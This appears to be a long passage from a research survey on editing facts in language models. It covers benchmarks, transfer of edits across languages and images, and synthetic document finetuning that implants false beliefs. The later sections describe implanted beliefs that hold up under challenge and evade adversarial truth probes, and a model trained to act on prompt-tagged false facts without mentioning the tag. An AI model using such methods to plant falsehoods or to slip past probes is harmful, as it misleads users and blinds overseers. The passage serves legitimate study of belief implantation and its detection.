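Scores from different papers can't be compared directly. ROME edits to GPT-J scored 7.4% on MQuAKE's invented edits in the original paper, 23.2% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues and 26.3% in *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025). HYPE, the method that last paper proposes, scored 46.7% on two-step questions and 23.1% on four-step ones.

Some methods keep the new facts outside the weights. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues introduced with MQuAKE, splits a question into parts and checks each provisional answer against a list of edits. With GPT-3.5, it correctly answered 91.1% of the questions about real changes. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a graph of facts that the edit may affect. These methods can work well, but they leave the old answer in the network and correct it while the model is answering.

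### Which other facts should change

All these tests depend on knowing what should follow from an edit. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues argue that this is often undetermined. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, several new addresses would be possible, with little reason to prefer one. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much.

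Some benchmark items expect one answer when others are also reasonable. If an edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, MQuAKE expects the model to keep his job at the University of Glasgow. But one could just as reasonably conclude that he worked at Pixar, and then the old answer, Emeryville, where Pixar is based, would still be right. RippleEdits assumes that siblings have the same mother, although half-siblings may not. If an edit gives Prince a sibling with a different mother, one could change either person's mother or treat them as half-siblings. EchoEdit updates a person's citizenship when their birthplace changes, which is often reasonable but does not always follow.

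An edit can also alter related facts unintentionally. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, found this when they used AlphaEdit on models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, especially when the edited fact concerned a broad concept. An edit that changes more facts therefore does not necessarily make the model more consistent.

To get a clear standard for what an edit should change, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on an artificial world where a person's education makes some occupations more likely than others. A separate statistical model calculated how likely each occupation should be after an edit to the person's education. The language model learned every edit, but when an edit should have changed the most likely occupation, the model gave the new occupation only 1% of the time.

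This shows that edits can fail even when the correct consequence is known. But the model had just 83 million parameters, and even before any edit it broke basic rules of logic, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. It may have memorised education and occupation without learning the connection between them. A larger model might do better.

Hase and colleagues distinguish these likely consequences from the certain ones that MQuAKE and RippleEdits are meant to test. Many items in the two benchmarks have answers that follow with certainty. If Sunak is prime minister and is married to Murty, then the prime minister is married to Murty. Likewise, because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, his new sibling must also be a sibling of the label's founder. The objection therefore does not undermine ROME's score of 0.3% on MQuAKE's real changes or its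 poor scores on RippleEdits questions that combine two facts.

Ambiguity is a stronger objection to the results for the invented MQuAKE edits. But Llama-3-8B still gave the expected answer to 57% of those questions when edited with CaKE, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the main reason it did so for only 15.5% when edited with ROME. The comparison between layers is the least affected, because He and colleagues asked the same questions whichever layer they edited, and a question is as ambiguous after an edit to layer 5 as after one to layer 20.

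## The same fact in another language or in a picture

Two-step questions are hard for edited models partly because they leave out the subject's name. A question in Hindi about the Eiffel Tower requires only one fact, but the tower's name is in different letters, and a photograph of the tower contains no name at all. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit attach the new answer to a key computed from the name, so an edit made in English may have no effect in either case.

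### English edits tested in other languages

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* made CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B in English and then asked about the facts in five languages. An edit succeeded if the new answer became more probable than the old one. The last column shows how much of ROME's change the subject's name activates, which depends on how much the name's key overlaps with the edited key.

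| Language of the question | AlphaEdit success | ROME success | Share of ROME's change activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | 50.8% | 1 |
| German | 89.6% | 72.6% | 0.21 |
| Hindi | 58.7% | 49.6% | 0.03 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | 46.7% | 0.02 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | 33.6% | 0.09 |

AlphaEdit's scores of 54–59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese probably overstate its effect, because a model sometimes prefers the new, false answer even before an edit. A better measure is how much the edit raised the log-probability of the new answer relative to the old one. The increase was 7.9 in English and 4.6 in German, but only 0.16 to 0.29 in the other three languages. ROME's scores are harder to interpret, since it succeeded on only half of the English questions.

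The results also depend on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, English edits made with AlphaEdit raised the same measure by 13.8 in English and by 6.1 to 9.9 in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. English edits had five times as much effect on Urdu questions as edits made in Urdu. This may mean that English edits make the new answers more likely on many prompts, including unrelated ones.

Translated benchmarks can be misleading because they often ask about people and places that are obscure in the other language. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, instead started with 1,010 facts chosen for Chinese readers, on subjects such as history and literature, and then produced English versions. They made 1,000 edits at once with MEMIT and measured how many of the new answer's tokens the model got right:

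| Model | Language of the edits | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Chinese | 67.6% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | English | 46.6% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Both | 63.9% | 82.1% |

Most of the 44.4% score on Chinese questions after English edits in Llama-3-8B is probably due to chance overlap between answers. PMET, another editing method, scored 42–43% on Chinese questions and about 20% on English ones whichever language the edits were in, so it seems to have changed very little. If an unedited model would score roughly the same, MEMIT's edits hardly carried over from English to Chinese or from Chinese to English.

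Hu and colleagues got the model to give one new answer in Chinese and a different one in English. The changes that the two edits made to the model's internal values were nearly at right angles, and editing in both languages produced almost exactly their sum. The researchers conclude that the model stores each language's knowledge in a separate subspace. But the editing method alone could produce this pattern. If the Chinese and English names have keys that barely overlap, each edit adds an entry that the other language doesn't use, even if the model originally had a single copy of the fact.

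Editing the fact in every language is therefore workable but laborious. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) instead trains a model in advance to carry edits from one language to another and reports better results than earlier methods in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Script and the amount of training text

German is closely related to English, shares its alphabet and has plenty of text online, and any of these could explain why edits transfer well between the two languages. Hindi and Urdu help isolate the effect of script, because they are very similar languages written in different scripts. In Llama-3.1-8B, ROME edits made in German kept 68% of their effect on English questions, but edits made in Hindi or Urdu kept only 7–9% of their effect in the other language. This suggests that script matters a lot. Ifergan and colleagues also found that edits transfer better between languages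 with the same script. However, AlphaEdit edits kept 86% of their effect from Hindi to Urdu and 46% from Urdu to Hindi, so a change of script doesn't always block an edit.

There is less evidence that the amount of training text matters. Chinese has far more text online than Urdu, yet English ROME edits succeeded less often in Chinese than in Urdu. ROME edits made in Urdu worked well on Urdu questions, so Urdu is not especially hard to edit. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-2 with extensive further training on Chinese text. After Chinese edits with MEMIT, it scored 30.3% on English questions, about the same as after PMET's ineffective edits, so the extra Chinese text did not noticeably help edits carry over between the languages.

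### Whether languages share one copy of a fact

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, typically with about 2 million parameters, to study how sharing develops. The models learned when and where thousands of invented people were born and died, in two artificial languages. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

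Accuracy depended on whether a model represented the same fact similarly in both languages. The researchers measured this with a unification score,

score = average of (similarity between languages ÷ similarity within one language).

For example, if a fact's internal representations have a similarity of 0.6 across the two languages and 0.8 within one of them, its score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Across many models, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

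Models tended to separate the languages if they learned to tell them apart before they learned the facts. Two properties of the training data encouraged this:

- **Language predicts the answer.** Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often, so recognising Spanish helps a model guess a birthplace. When the researchers added new facts to even out such differences, recall across languages improved, although no more facts appeared in both languages.
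- **Language is easy to recognise.** The researchers trained models that read one character at a time. Writing one language in capitals and the other in lower case made recall across languages worse.

The second property would help explain why script matters. Four recent open models gave answers more consistent with their English ones in languages that shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. The small models are much simpler than these four, and their two languages spelled every name the same way. Blum and colleagues did not edit any facts, but an edit would presumably carry over more easily in a model with unified representations.

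Large models seem to share part of what they use to recall a fact. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied models that replace the usual MLP sublayer with many small ones, called experts. A router chooses which experts process each token, in these models eight out of 128 per layer. The researchers asked difficult questions in 12 to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router used more in languages where the model answered correctly. They then switched off up to 25 of these experts, out of about 6,000, and asked again:

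| Result | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost after switching off as many random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Lost after switching off experts for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Questions the model then failed in every language | 69 of 381 | 38 of 325 |

A small set of experts can therefore be necessary for the same fact in several languages. But the model could still answer more than four-fifths of the questions in at least one language. The ablation also worked less well for facts that the model knew in over 80% of the languages, perhaps because it had more ways of recalling them.

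The method can't measure how much storage is specific to one language, because it looks for experts that several languages share. The experts it finds may help identify the subject without storing the fact. Since the method needs questions that the model gets wrong in some languages, it mostly covers obscure facts, which may have fewer routes than a well-known fact such as the capital of France.

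### How a picture reaches the language model

Many vision-language models join an image network to a language model, and process a picture in three steps:

1. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector.
2. An adapter converts these into vectors of the kind that the language model uses for tokens.
3. The language model processes the patches together with the words of the question.

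If a user shows such a model a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asks which city the tower is in, the language model receives image patches but not the tower's name. It has to recognise the tower before it can use what it learned about it from text. If it does so early enough, the patches may produce a key similar to the name's key and activate the edit. If it recognises the tower only after the edited layer, the question bypasses the edit, as can happen when the model identifies the subject of a two-step question too late.

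Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found that late recognition is common. They tested 14 vision-language models on questions about the subject of a picture, and compared the results with those of the same model, or its underlying language model, when given the subject's name instead. They counted only subjects the vision-language model had recognised. Eleven models did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, answered 19% of questions correctly from pictures, while its language model answered 30% correctly from names. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) reports a larger average drop of 59%.

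In three LLaVA models, probes could reliably identify the object in a picture only from the middle or late layers. The early MLP sublayers that help recall facts from a name contributed little to recall from a picture. When Venhoff and colleagues copied those sublayers' outputs from a run with the name into a run with the picture, the models corrected 35% of their mistakes on average, compared with 16% when the outputs went to random positions. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes could identify the object from the early layers onwards, and the models used similar parts of the network to recall facts from pictures and from names. An edit to the early layers should therefore be more likely to change what these two models recall from pictures than what LLaVA does, but the researchers did not test any edits.

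### Separate components for text and images

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, traced the circuits that three vision-language models use for five tasks, each with a text and an image version. In the factual task, the model had to give a property of a person or landmark, such as a landmark's country, from either a name or a photograph. The text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. The researchers then replaced part of each circuit with the corresponding part of the other:

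| Part of the prompt | Overlap between the circuits | Effect of exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Text or image that the question is about | Almost none | No better than random components |
| Question | 12% | Little loss |
| Last token, where the answer forms | 38% | Little loss |

The components that process the question differ between the two circuits but can substitute for each other, which Nikankin and colleagues describe as a form of redundancy. An edit to one set might therefore leave the other unchanged. ROME edits at the subject's name, where the text and image circuits share almost nothing. A change near the last token would be more likely to affect both. But some of the difference between the circuits may be noise from the tracing, as it was when researchers compared circuits for reworded instructions.

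Models that also generate images show a similar separation. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-5 could draw a near-perfect copy of a Harry Potter film poster but could not reliably describe it in words. This is somewhat like Cohen and Dehaene's patients, who could compare numbers that they misread aloud.

### Edits tested from text to pictures and back

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, tested edits in both directions. In one test, they edited a fact in text and asked about it with a picture of the subject. In the other, they made the edit with a picture and asked about it in text. The results for InstructBLIP, a model with 7 billion parameters, were:

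| Method | Text edit, text question | Text edit, picture question | Picture edit, picture question | Picture edit, text question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning the language model | 99.5% | 90.4% | 91.7% | 86.5% |
| MEND | 66.5% | 55.9% | 70.6% | 50.5% |
| New fact in the prompt | 81.1% | 73.7% | 71.6% | 48.2% |

Finetuning appears to work very well in both directions, but it left fewer than 5% of unrelated answers unchanged. The model may have learned to give the new answer to almost anything. A third test supports this. The researchers trained the model to identify the subject of a picture as a different person or thing, then asked for a fact about the new subject, so that repeating the trained answer would be wrong. After finetuning, the model named the new subject 98.5% of the time but gave the right fact only 9.1% of the time. MEND did less damage and still kept over 70% of its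 success in each direction. It did much worse in the other model tested, MiniGPT-v2, where only 3% of its text edits worked even on text questions. Its picture edits there worked on 34% of picture questions but only 7% of text questions.

*MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models and also found that updates carried over inconsistently between text and pictures. When asked about an updated fact with a new picture, InternVL2.5-8B gave the new answer 35.2% of the time and the old one 5.5% of the time after full finetuning. With WISE, it gave the new answer 6.1% of the time and the old one 39.5%. Since WISE leaves the original weights in place, the old answer can return whenever a picture fails to trigger the edit.

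Text edits carry over even less well when the model has to draw the fact. According to *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), the generated pictures showed the new fact only about an eighth to a quarter as often as the model stated it in text. Part of the drop comes from the difficulty of drawing the right subject and making the changed detail clear.

### A second copy or an edit that stays inactive

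When an edited model still gives the old answer to a Hindi question or a photograph, the network may have stored that answer a second time, in a place the edit did not change. It is also possible that the Hindi name or the picture never activates the edited entry. In that case, the old answer still comes through some route, but not necessarily from a second copy. For example, English and Hindi might share one copy in later layers, and the edit might outweigh it only when the prompt contains the English name.

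Researchers can test whether inactivity alone can cause failure by using facts that have no old answer. Blum and colleagues used invented people, and some models could not recall a person's birthplace in the second language although they had never learned a competing one. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also used invented people and found the same kind of gap between text and images, with knowledge carrying over less well from text to images than from images to text. A new fact can therefore fail to carry over even when the model has no second copy of an old one.

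Another approach is to make the foreign name activate the edit and see whether the answer changes. The researchers who tested English edits in Llama-3.1-8B tried this by training the model to represent the same subject more similarly across languages. They then repeated their ROME edits:

| Language of the question | Share of the change activated, before and after training | Success, before and after training |
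|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21, 0.86 | 72.6%, 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03, 0.62 | 49.6%, 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02, 0.52 | 46.7%, 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09, 0.58 | 33.6%, 39.5% |

Activation rose greatly in every language, but success improved clearly only in Urdu and Chinese. The researchers' explanation is that an English edit writes a different change from the one Hindi needs. Let r₁ be the change that the English edit writes, r₂ the change that a Hindi edit would write, and a the share of r₁ that the Hindi name activates. They split r₂ into a part in the same direction as r₁, equal to γr₁, and a part at right angles to it, r⊥. The mismatch is then

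|r₂ − ar₁|² / |r₁|² = (γ − a)² + |r⊥|² / |r₁|².

With the average values for Hindi before training, this is roughly (0.23 − 0.03)² + 0.90² = 0.04 + 0.81. Almost all of the mismatch comes from the perpendicular part, which extra activation cannot supply.

English and Hindi may still share one copy of the fact, because a Hindi edit also has to produce a Hindi word, which may require a different change. In a small test with 21 facts, the part at right angles was 0.72 times as long as r₁ for an English paraphrase, compared with 0.94 for Hindi, so much of the mismatch arises without any change of language. ROME's success rate in English was also just 51%, so a Hindi score of 50% may be about as high as these edits could achieve even with full activation. Repeating the experiment with edits that reliably work in English would be more informative.

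The simplest test for pictures is to have the model name the subject before it answers. Suppose a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome answers "Paris" when it is shown a picture of the tower, but "Rome" once it has written the tower's name. The picture alone probably failed to activate the edit. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* found that stating the edited fact in words first helped the model draw it. In a study of unedited models, Venhoff and colleagues found that reasoning in writing raised Pixtral-Large's accuracy from 56% to 71% with pictures, but only from 68% to 72% with names.

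Activation patching could test this more directly. Researchers could save the edited model's internal values at the words "Eiffel Tower" and insert them while the model processes the photograph. If the answer changed to "Rome", that would show that the edit works with pictures once something activates it. The model might still contain a second copy of "Paris", though, because a strong edit could outweigh it.

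To look for a second copy of a fact, researchers need to use ablation. In the unedited model, they could switch off the components that recall "Paris" from the English name, then ask in Hindi or show the photograph. If the model still answered "Paris", other components would be enough to recall it. The expert ablations by Bandarkar and colleagues come closest to this for languages, but they removed experts that several languages shared. Researchers could instead remove only the components required for English, and then edit those same components. This would show whether the Hindi answers that survive the ablation are also the ones that an English edit fails to change.

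## Teaching a false fact about baking through thousands of documents

Most cakes bake at about 350 °F (177 °C). In 2025, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to treat 450 °F (232 °C) as the usual temperature. They checked whether the model would use that figure in related tasks and defend it under questioning. Most of the edits described so far started from one short statement, but this one used 40,000 documents, which may be why it affected more of the model's answers. Even so, some models trained this way applied a claim in one setting and rejected it in another.

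### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The procedure, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), has five steps:

1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. In the baking world, professionals also use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter.
2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then proposes specific documents of each type.
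3. It writes the documents, criticises them and revises them. They average about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and cost about 80 dollars per claim.
4. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts.
5. They finetune the model with LoRA to predict the next token throughout this collection, except for the marker itself.

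The description of the world settles some consequences that a one-sentence edit leaves open. For example, if gravity followed a different law, the description could specify whether a year would still be the same length.

The marker and the web texts keep the model from bringing up the claim where it isn't relevant. Without them, a model taught false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy.

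Models usually began to accept a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and implausible claims needed more. Repeating a small set of documents worked well for plausible claims, but less well for the false claim that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to tell reviewers to skip code. 80% of the model's answers agreed with this claim after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% did after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

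### Why varied documents might reach more routes

Slocum and colleagues also kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only their variety. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did as well on direct questions about the claim as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in indirectly related tasks.

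One interpretation is that varied documents put pressure on more of the routes to the old answer. When a model is trained to predict the next word, the pressure to lower a wrong word's score equals the probability the model currently gives that word. In the invented example about the capital of France, after the edit to route A, the model gives Paris a probability of about 0.25% on the original question and 60% on the rephrased one. More training on the original question would therefore put almost no pressure on Paris, even though route B still carries it. Training on the rephrased question would put about 240 times as much. A varied collection is more likely to include texts on which a route that the edit missed would produce the old answer.

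But varied documents might instead make the new route active in more contexts, so that the new answer outweighs the old one more often without removing it. Slocum and colleagues did not trace routes or switch off components, so their results fit both explanations.

The weight change can be small. The researchers normally used LoRA updates of rank 64, but rank-one updates also worked well after ten passes through the documents. ROME's update also has rank one, but it changes only one matrix, while LoRA usually changes many. So low rank is probably not the main reason ROME's edits fail to spread.

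### Plausibility and belief depth

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, normally one per model, and sorted them by how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew:

| Grade | Claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's President Assad in December 2024 failed | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voted in 2022 to remove abortion rights from its constitution | Reports of a recent event |
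| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

The baking claim counts as egregious. The grades are only a rough guide, and the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer also predicted how well SDF would work. In most tests, that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims.

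Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it still asserted the fact when challenged, and whether its internal values for the fact resembled those for true statements it learned in training. They compared SDF with AlphaEdit, a locate-and-edit method, and with prompting. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one.

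| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Keeps it when told that its training included something false | Much less than before | Rarely | Almost as much as before |
| Keeps it in a debate | Often gives it up | Rarely | Usually, except for some egregious claims |
| Ordinary truth probe reads it as true | Usually | Less often | Usually |
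| Adversarial truth probe fails to detect it | Rarely | Rarely | Only for the most plausible claims |

### Using the claim in related tasks

For the baking claim, the researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, which requires a temperature. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries and roughly how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Neither of these questions mentions the claim, but hotter ovens could affect both answers. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth.

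Models edited with SDF or given a prompt generally used the implanted claims, though less often when the claims were egregious and the tasks were practical, such as coding. Models edited with AlphaEdit rarely used them. One subtle claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the SDF and prompted models recommended it and cited the invented research. The AlphaEdit model listed arguments for each side and did not mention the claim.

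SDF also carried over to other languages. Models trained on English documents gave the false answer as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as when asked in English. In a smaller Llama model, English edits made with ROME and AlphaEdit had much less effect in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. SDF's success across languages doesn't show that the languages share one copy of each fact, because prompting carried over just as well without changing any copy.

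The results for practical tasks may overstate how often the models used a claim, because the researchers left out responses that did not clearly favour either version. For example, a travel plan that did not use the relevant fact would not count against the edit.

In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe this kind of failure as one of their biggest problems. Their models, mostly gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, recalled implanted facts well when asked directly but often failed to use them in tasks. For example, a model might learn that European regulators prefer defensive programming but ignore this when rewriting a program in TypeScript. In some experiments, they got better results by writing documents about the kind of task they planned to test, in this case TypeScript programs for European companies.

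They also removed the marker from the documents, and sometimes left out the web texts, so that the models would recall the fact more readily. A model trained with the marker can learn to bring up the fact mainly when the marker is present. But a model that recalls the fact more readily can also bring it up where it doesn't belong. The training also damaged some models in other ways. For example, gpt-oss-120b ended 2–10% of its answers with random tokens or unrelated text.

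If a model can state a fact but does not use it in a task, the fact may be stored well enough, but the task may not activate it. Højmark and Scheurer improved their results partly by making the training documents more like the test, so a good result on a task may depend on whether the training covered similar tasks.

### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair test

AlphaEdit is meant for simple facts, but Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole stories, so they split each description into single-sentence claims. A language model then turned each claim into an edit with a subject, an old object and a new object.

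AlphaEdit is poorly suited to this. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect the edit with the rest of the story. Adding the state, year and subject of the vote makes the sentence clear, but AlphaEdit then computes its key from a vector that also reflects the added words. Some claims barely fit the format, such as that the result of 2 + 2 varies from place to place.

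The researchers tried to improve AlphaEdit's results by rewording the edits and making several versions of each claim, but adding versions didn't consistently help. They also used causal tracing to choose a single layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues had found that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer, so another choice might have worked better.

The comparison therefore shows that SDF is much better than AlphaEdit at implanting stories, but it does not measure how much better SDF would be at changing simple facts. The unsuitable format probably widened the gap between the methods. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AlphaEdit also had trouble with simple facts in the earlier tests when researchers reversed the question or let the model reason first. A fairer comparison would use both methods to change the same simple facts, then give the models the same tests of belief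 depth.

### Challenging the model

The researchers tested how well the false belief resisted challenge in three main ways. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the mistakes in a text that repeated the claim. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim for four turns of conversation.

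The methods differed on the Kansas vote, in which 59% of voters rejected the amendment. After the warning about false training, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered that it had failed. When asked what was false in a text about the vote, the SDF model questioned a detail about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model corrected the result and gave the real percentage.

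A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the prompted model still contained the old answer, and these challenges could bring it out. With SDF, the same challenges usually didn't bring out the old answer, except for the least plausible claims. The old answer may have gone, or the new one may have been strong enough to outweigh it in these tests too.

SDF models often gave up the false claim they had been taught when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This is weak evidence that they still had the old answer, because they could have taken it from the search result. The unedited model was about as easy to mislead with a false search result as the SDF models were to correct with a true one.

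### Believing a claim or playing along

*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing the role of a believer. It suggests testing with harmful false beliefs, which a model might refuse to act out.

Slocum and colleagues also told the unedited model to pretend that a false claim was true, then put it in situations where acting on the claim would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, this model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did. The SDF model was therefore probably doing more than ordinary pretending, although training could also produce role-play that is harder to interrupt.

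Another experiment shows that heavy training can leave the old answer in place. The researchers trained models on conversations that repeated a false claim, but each conversation began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. Without the instruction, the models no longer gave the false answer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed a part of the model that it uses for role-play and left the part it uses for ordinary answers mostly unchanged.

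A warning alone did not have this effect. When every document began by stating that someone had written it to make language models believe something false, training still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as before. The models learned these claims even though they could recognise the documents as false when asked.

### An inverse cube law used and rejected

The gravity claim is the clearest case of a model treating an implanted fact as true in one setting and false in another. In Newton's law, the force between two masses is Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance r reduces the force to a quarter. The false version replaces r² with r³, so doubling the distance reduces the force to an eighth. After SDF, the model used the false formula to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the inverse cube law, it correctly identified the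 law as false.

The gravity model must have been able to use some knowledge that conflicted with its training. The request to find a mistake alone does not explain why it rejected the text's claim, because the Kansas model received the same kind of request and did not reject its main claim. Other models also usually failed to find the falsehood when the claim was more plausible.

That knowledge may have come from other facts that depend on the inverse square law, rather than from a separate copy of Newton's formula. The documents probably left most of those facts unchanged. Jupiter, for example, is about 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is. With an inverse square law, its year should last 5.2^1.5, or about 11.9, Earth years, which is correct. With an inverse cube law, it should last 5.2², or about 27. A model that can still recall the length of Jupiter's year could use that fact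 to infer that the new law is wrong, even if it can no longer recall the old one directly.

Facts with fewer connections should be easier to replace, which may be why SDF worked better for the Kansas vote than for gravity. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly suggests that whether a belief changes with context depends mostly on its content and less on how the model acquired it.

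Researchers could test whether the old formula itself survived by asking the gravity model to write down the correct law after it has rejected the false one. They could also copy the model's internal values from the criticism task into its processing of a physics problem and see whether it switches to the inverse square law. If it does, the network has both laws available, and the task determines which one it uses.

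### Longer reasoning

Reasoning gives a model a chance to detect such conflicts, and can also help it recover facts through other question formats. Slocum and colleagues therefore implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers. Two claims were egregious, two were subtle and two concerned events before the cutoff. They lengthened the model's reasoning by asking for up to 30 steps, asking for more rigorous analysis, telling it to think for as long as a working day, and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens.

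None of these consistently reduced the rate of false answers. In at most 10% of cases, the model began its reasoning favoring one answer and ended favoring the other. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, the model considered 350 °F, described it as common advice, and still chose 450 °F after nearly 1,000 tokens.

By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found that most ROME and AlphaEdit edits to the same model failed once it reasoned before answering, although they used different facts and tests. In their study, edits made by ordinary finetuning on reworded questions also survived reasoning, which suggests that training on varied text matters more than anything specific to documents.

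The researchers limited the test to 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself beyond that length. A model that can reason productively for longer might find more contradictions. They also left out the gravity claim, which was the most likely to fail under careful reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may keep their beliefs because current training does not reward them for questioning those beliefs.

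### What truth probes can and cannot detect

A model could give false answers while still representing them internally as false. To test for this, the researchers trained ordinary truth probes on 200 simple statements about categories, such as whether a name belongs to a company or a plant. Half the statements were true and half were false. The researchers then applied the probes to the implanted claims. For the baking claim, an edit succeeded if the probe classified 450 °F as true and 350 °F as false.

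SDF and prompting both usually led the probe to classify false claims as true, except for the most egregious ones. But the prompted model's weights still contained the old answer, and the model returned to it when challenged. This makes the probe's result hard to rely on as evidence that an old fact is gone.

Adversarial probes are a stricter test because they are trained on implanted facts as well as ordinary ones. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Such a probe should be able to find any single direction in the model's internal values that separates falsehoods from truths across topics.

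The probes detected most of the false claims, but they missed all of the SDF claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The three earlier events are more informative here because the model had never learned what really happened after the cutoff, so the later claims had no old answer to replace.

A probe can also detect a difference unrelated to disbelief. The synthetic documents used words that express surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and one probe seemed to respond partly to whether something was normal or surprising. It also responded to hypothetical situations. The true implanted facts were meant to control for such differences, since they came from synthetic documents too. When the researchers left these facts out of the probe's training, the probe detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, probably because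 it could then use signs of synthetic text.

Even when these probes fail to detect a claim, the old answer could still influence what the model produces in some other context. The probes look only for a linear separation at one layer, and they test how the model represents a statement it is reading.

### A model that accepts any fact in its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt, whereas synthetic document finetuning (SDF) normally needs a new training run for each set of facts. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before the document, and then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

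A response counted as a success if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On questions about implications and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained with SDF on the particular fact, except for events after the cutoff. However, it was less resistant to challenges. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, usually mentioned the tag and succeeded at most 20% of the time.

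This method qualifies the results of the tests of belief depth. The documents did not cover the test facts, and the researchers chose a training setting that kept the model from giving false facts when the tag was empty. The old answer was therefore still in the network, even while the model confidently used the new one and made up evidence for it.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the models with the Jacobian lens, which converts internal values into the words they make more likely. Just after a model had read the fact in the tag, they counted how many of its ten leading words meant something like "false" or "wrong":

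| Model | Fact in the tag | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on this false fact | False | 0.006 |
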